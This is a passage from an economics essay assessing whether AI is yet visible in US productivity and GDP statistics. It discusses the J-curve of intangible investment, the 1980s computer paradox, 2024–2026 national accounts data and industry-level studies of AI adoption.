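Measured productivity first falls 10 percent, though the employees are producing as much as before. It then rises 28 percent in one year, while true productivity rises 11 percent. The final figure is too high because part of the measured gain is the return on two years of earlier investment, not better productivity. Plotted over time, the error forms a J, dipping below zero and later rising above it.

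Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from the stock market, which often values companies at far more than their recorded assets. If investors pay extra for companies with more software, the difference may reflect the training and reorganisation that came with the software. An obvious weakness is that investors also pay extra for companies that face little competition.

Counting hidden investment related to research, software and hardware raises the level of total factor productivity to 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The effect was large and continuing for software and weaker for hardware. The 2018 paper described the effects of AI as "small but growing".

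These are differences in the level of productivity, so the effect on growth is much smaller. A rise from 11.3 to 15.9 percent over 13 years adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Even that may be an overestimate, since Byrne and colleagues' separate correction for intangibles added nothing to labour productivity growth after 2004.

A J-curve could therefore hide a modest acceleration, but is very unlikely to hide a doubling of output in four years. If true output doubled in that time while measured output grew 3 percent a year, about 44 percent of true output in the fourth year would have to be unrecorded investment such as training and reorganisation. A smaller J-curve could still mislead people about timing, because part of a later surge in measured productivity would be the return on work that companies had done years before.

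### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years between this remark and a consensus among economists that computers and related technology had contributed greatly to US growth.

US labour productivity did not speed up until about 1995, eight years after Solow's remark, and economists took about another five years to agree on the cause. Productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the two decades before 1995 and more than 3 percent a year in the decade after.

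The first eight years look mostly like slow adoption. BEA later applied chain-weighting to earlier decades, and in 1999 it began counting software as investment and revised the figures back to 1959. If the old methods had hidden a computer-driven boom in the 1980s, these revisions should have revealed it, but the revised figures still show the acceleration beginning around 1995. Computers were a small part of the economy in 1987, and companies were still learning to use them. Some of that learning was probably unmeasured investment of the J-curve kind, so the published figures may have made adoption look slower than it was.

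Slow statistics contributed more to the last five years. Economists needed several years of data to rule out chance, and some of the most important improvements to the statistics came only at the end of the period. The national accounts did not count software as investment until 1999, and the BLS was still extending quality-adjusted prices to more information technology in the late 1990s.

The eventual consensus was also more limited than Solow's remark might suggest. Producing and investing in information technology accounted for more than a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, but Highfill and Samuels report little evidence of wider spillovers to the companies that used it.

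AI may not follow the same timetable. Companies can start using a chatbot without buying much equipment, which should speed adoption. But BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* notes that this also makes AI harder to trace than computers were, because economists measured the effect of computers partly by tracking companies' purchases of them.

Highfill and Samuels looked for early signs by comparing the industries that used AI most with all the others, before and after 2021. In their main analysis, AI use was associated with higher productivity and less use of labour and other inputs, the opposite of the initial dip that a J-curve predicts. But the results weakened when they assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread, and the industries that used AI most, such as information and professional services, could have outperformed the others after the pandemic for reasons unrelated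 to AI.

The survey data were also limited. Only 4.4 percent of companies reported using AI in 2023, and in the previous year's data almost a quarter did not know whether they used it. The questions also changed between surveys. Highfill and Samuels published their estimates in February 2026, but the growth figures ended in 2023, too early to show what happened once AI use became common.

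## What United States figures show for 2024 to 2026

AI has already become abruptly better at mathematics and software, so United States figures offer a first test of whether such a jump shows up in national totals. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, cite AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof has no price, so it enters GDP only through the cost of the research. Software is a fairer test because companies throughout the economy buy, write and sell it. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every several months.

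### Growth and productivity

BEA estimates that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, revised from 3.4 percent in the first estimate, after 2.2 percent in the second quarter. That is above the average since 1947, which Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts at 3.1 percent, but less than a quarter of the 19 percent needed to double GDP in four years. A single quarter is also weak evidence of a trend. Growth averaged about 2.4 percent over the latest four quarters, which include BEA's figures of 0.5 percent for the end of 2025 and 2.5 percent for the start of 2026.

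Labour productivity is a better place to look for AI's effects than GDP, which can also grow because people work more hours. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first published figure for businesses outside farming, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Productivity rose only 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Such gaps are common because annual rates magnify a single quarter's change. The gap was even larger in the January 2026 issue of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but there was none in the March issue. The table gives the first published figures.

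| Quarter | Productivity growth, annual rate | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

BLS calculated the 3.6 percent before BEA raised its estimate of GDP, so a later estimate is likely to be higher.

Chad Syverson examined the recent pickup in US productivity growth in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. Ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than ten years at the slower one. That would be a substantial gain, but productivity grew even faster between 1995 and 2004, at nearly 3 percent a year.

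Chance could explain much of the pickup. If quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the figure assumed earlier for GDP in calm times, the average of 17 quarters has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the pickup is only 0.7 points. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the latest year, no faster than its average since 2022, although AI improved greatly over that time.

### Building AI

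AI can raise GDP both when companies build it and when people use it. So far, the effect of building it is much easier to see. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, cites BEA's first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with investment in information processing equipment up 37.4 percent and investment in software up 9.6 percent.

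Much of the equipment is imported, which reduces its effect on US GDP. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 percent, but imports of computers grew 236 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth that quarter before subtracting imports, and about 0.3 points afterwards. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average net contribution at around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply nearer 15 percent.

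Soto and colleagues extend a similar calculation to the first quarter of 2026. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract only part of net computer imports, because households buy some of the imported computers. They base that part on how imports divide between capital goods and consumer goods. They find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth, but the net amount varied considerably from quarter to quarter. Econbrowser similarly describes a big contribution from AI investment in the third quarter of 2026, and a more modest one after subtracting imports.

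Published estimates of AI's share of growth range from about a fifth to nine-tenths. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports one of the most recent estimates. Carpinelli and colleagues collected or calculated the others in the table.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% of the growth in demand |
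| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment, including imports | 70% of GDP growth |
| J.P. Morgan | 2025 | AI-related capital spending | 1.1 points of GDP growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Output of three technology industries | About 40% of GDP growth |
| PYMNTS | August 2026 | "AI-related developments" | About a third of GDP growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | About 20% of GDP growth |

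Besides imports, the estimates differ mainly because a share of GDP growth depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. GDP growth averaged only 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025 because output fell in the first quarter. A contribution of 1.1 percentage points is about 70 percent of that, so J.P. Morgan and Evercore may be describing almost the same amount of investment. In the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew 4.3 percent, the same contribution would have been only 26 percent of growth.

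The estimates also cover different things. Most use broad categories that include ordinary office computers and all business software. Some include only spending above its pre-2023 trend, as an attempt to isolate AI. The 40 percent figure covers what technology industries produced, including cloud services, so it includes both building AI and using it.

None of these shares shows how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that data centres are drawing construction workers away from other projects, and notes that investment in other structures has been falling since the start of 2025. Some of those projects would presumably have gone ahead without the AI boom. Baker also attributes strong consumer spending to stock market gains. If AI caused much of those gains, its total effect on demand is larger than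 the investment figures imply.

*Productivity Bite* points out that building data centres can raise measured output per hour even if nobody is using AI to work more efficiently, because this kind of investment needs relatively little labour. The large share of imported equipment limits this effect.

### Industries that use AI

The industry comparison by Highfill and Samuels is one attempt to isolate the effects of using AI. They counted an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022, which gave them 11 of the 61 private industries in BEA's data:

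| Annual growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |

The estimated effect, the difference between the two groups' changes, is 2.1 points a year for TFP and 1.3 points for labour productivity. Almost all of the labour productivity estimate comes from the slowdown in the other industries, because output per hour in the AI-intensive industries grew about as fast as before. That slowdown may partly reflect the aftermath of the pandemic rather than AI.

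When Highfill and Samuels classified industries by their AI use in 2018, to focus on early adopters, the estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 points for labour productivity, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. At the sector level, the two AI-intensive groups differ only in that finance and insurance replaces education. Because the estimated effect more than halves with this one change, it is not yet good evidence about AI in general.

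In their second paper, Highfill and Samuels found that prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries than in the others, and the result held when they used the 2018 classification. This doesn't independently confirm faster productivity growth, because in their accounts an industry's price growth equals the growth of its input costs minus its TFP growth. The two results are therefore partly the same fact. Inflation was also high after 2021, and prices in the other industries rose about 5.6 percent a year. Those industries included energy and food producers, whose prices rose for reasons unrelated to AI. Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI caused either result.

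BEA (2026) has since extended the underlying data to 2024. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. But economy-wide TFP growth was 0.60 percent a year, slightly lower than the 0.66 percent of 1997 to 2021. TFP in services grew faster than before, but manufacturing's contribution fell from 0.25 percentage points a year to −0.05. GDP growth still rose from 2.3 to 2.7 percent a year because the contribution of labour more than doubled.

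*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a more recent breakdown from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s. In the industries that contributed least, which together made up 64 percent of the economy, gains and losses cancelled out. All the net growth came from the remaining 36 percent, led by retail, information, professional services and real estate.

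Çakır Melek and Miller compared these gains with survey data on AI use. Differences in AI adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries. But they accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s, the measure that bears on the national pickup. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI.

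Syverson also finds a weak relationship between AI adoption and productivity gains. The correlation more than doubles when Syverson leaves out retail, where productivity rose a great deal with little use of AI. Syverson acknowledges that ignoring an inconvenient sector is risky. Retail's improvement is evidence that something other than AI was raising productivity.

The clearest jump in productivity is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose 2.2 percent. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. If it produces about 5.5 percent of GDP,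 the 6 points of growth above its average added roughly 0.3 points to the national figure.

The sector also includes companies that sell AI or run data centres. Their output per worker rises when demand for AI booms, even if their own staff don't use AI to work faster. The St. Louis Fed says only that AI-driven gains seem possible.

### Is an AI productivity gain already visible?

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the strongest case that AI is already raising US productivity, in a *Financial Times* article that Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity* quotes at length. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025 by 403,000, while GDP still appeared to be growing strongly, which suggested that output per worker was higher than previously thought. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown about 2.7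 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. In his view, companies had spent years reorganising around AI and were starting to benefit, as the J-curve predicts.

Part of this evidence has since weakened. The article gave GDP growth of 3.7 percent for the last quarter of 2025, but BEA's third estimate was 0.5 percent. The productivity figure held up better. BLS reported that productivity grew 2.8 percent over the year to that quarter, though year-over-year growth had slowed to 2.1 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

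The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy and that the growth could come from spending on AI infrastructure. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Andrew McAfee, another co-founder of the firm and a frequent co-author of Brynjolfsson's, supported Brynjolfsson's argument in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, but conceded that "probably here" would have been more accurate.

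Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. The result will not show whether AI was responsible, because Brynjolfsson would win if productivity had grown all decade at the rate it has since mid-2022.

Other economists see little or no effect. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of TFP that adjusts for how hard companies are working their existing staff and equipment. It grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent. If this measure is right, most of the gain came from extra equipment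 and busier workers, not better methods. But nobody directly observes how hard companies are working their resources, and a J-curve could be making measured TFP too low.

Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). But they have a reason to make their AI spending look worthwhile.

In November 2026 Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effects on aggregate productivity "appear to be small so far", and that most of the recent pickup predates generative AI. They finished most of their work in June, so the analysis largely excludes the latest data. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

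The timing supports their conclusion. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small. Syverson suggests that the surge in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic may have helped start it. AI could have taken over as a cause since then, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts. But the whole increase from 1.5 to 2.2 percent is hard to attribute to AI, because it began before companies were using the technology.

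### Which explanations fit the figures

Small shares of spending and slow adoption explain the figures best. Productivity has risen quickly in a few industries that use AI, but these are too small to change the total much, and other industries have slowed. Carollo and colleagues report that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. Enormous spending on chips has had a limited effect on US GDP because imports don't count toward it.

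A large hidden jump in output is very unlikely. Nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so real growth of 19 percent would have required prices to fall at a rate of about 11 percent, but BEA's price index for domestic purchases rose 2.7 percent. Real national income grew 4.4 percent, almost the same as real GDP, so there is no sign of large unrecorded production there either. Neither comparison can detect the value of free chatbots.

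A smaller error is quite possible. Carollo and colleagues say that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features to their products. The price index may not fully adjust for those features. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so missing 10 percentage points of improvement a year would understate GDP growth by about 0.2 points. That is too small to notice in a quarterly GDP figure, but more than a quarter of the pickup economists are trying to explain.

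Several explanations predict growth close to its old trend, and the figures cannot distinguish between them. AI may be useful for only a few tasks, companies may be slow to adopt it, or companies may be making large unrecorded investments in reorganising their work. Trammell's argument is even harder to test with these figures, because it concerns how GDP would have grown if people had invented different goods.

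Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. They found that the most exposed industries grew faster up to mid-2026, but that trends in all the groups stayed fairly consistent. *Productivity Bite* proposes comparing the United States with Europe, which has usually been slower to adopt new technology. A growing American lead would be suggestive, but the United States also has more AI companies and data centres, so the lead could come from building AI instead of using it.
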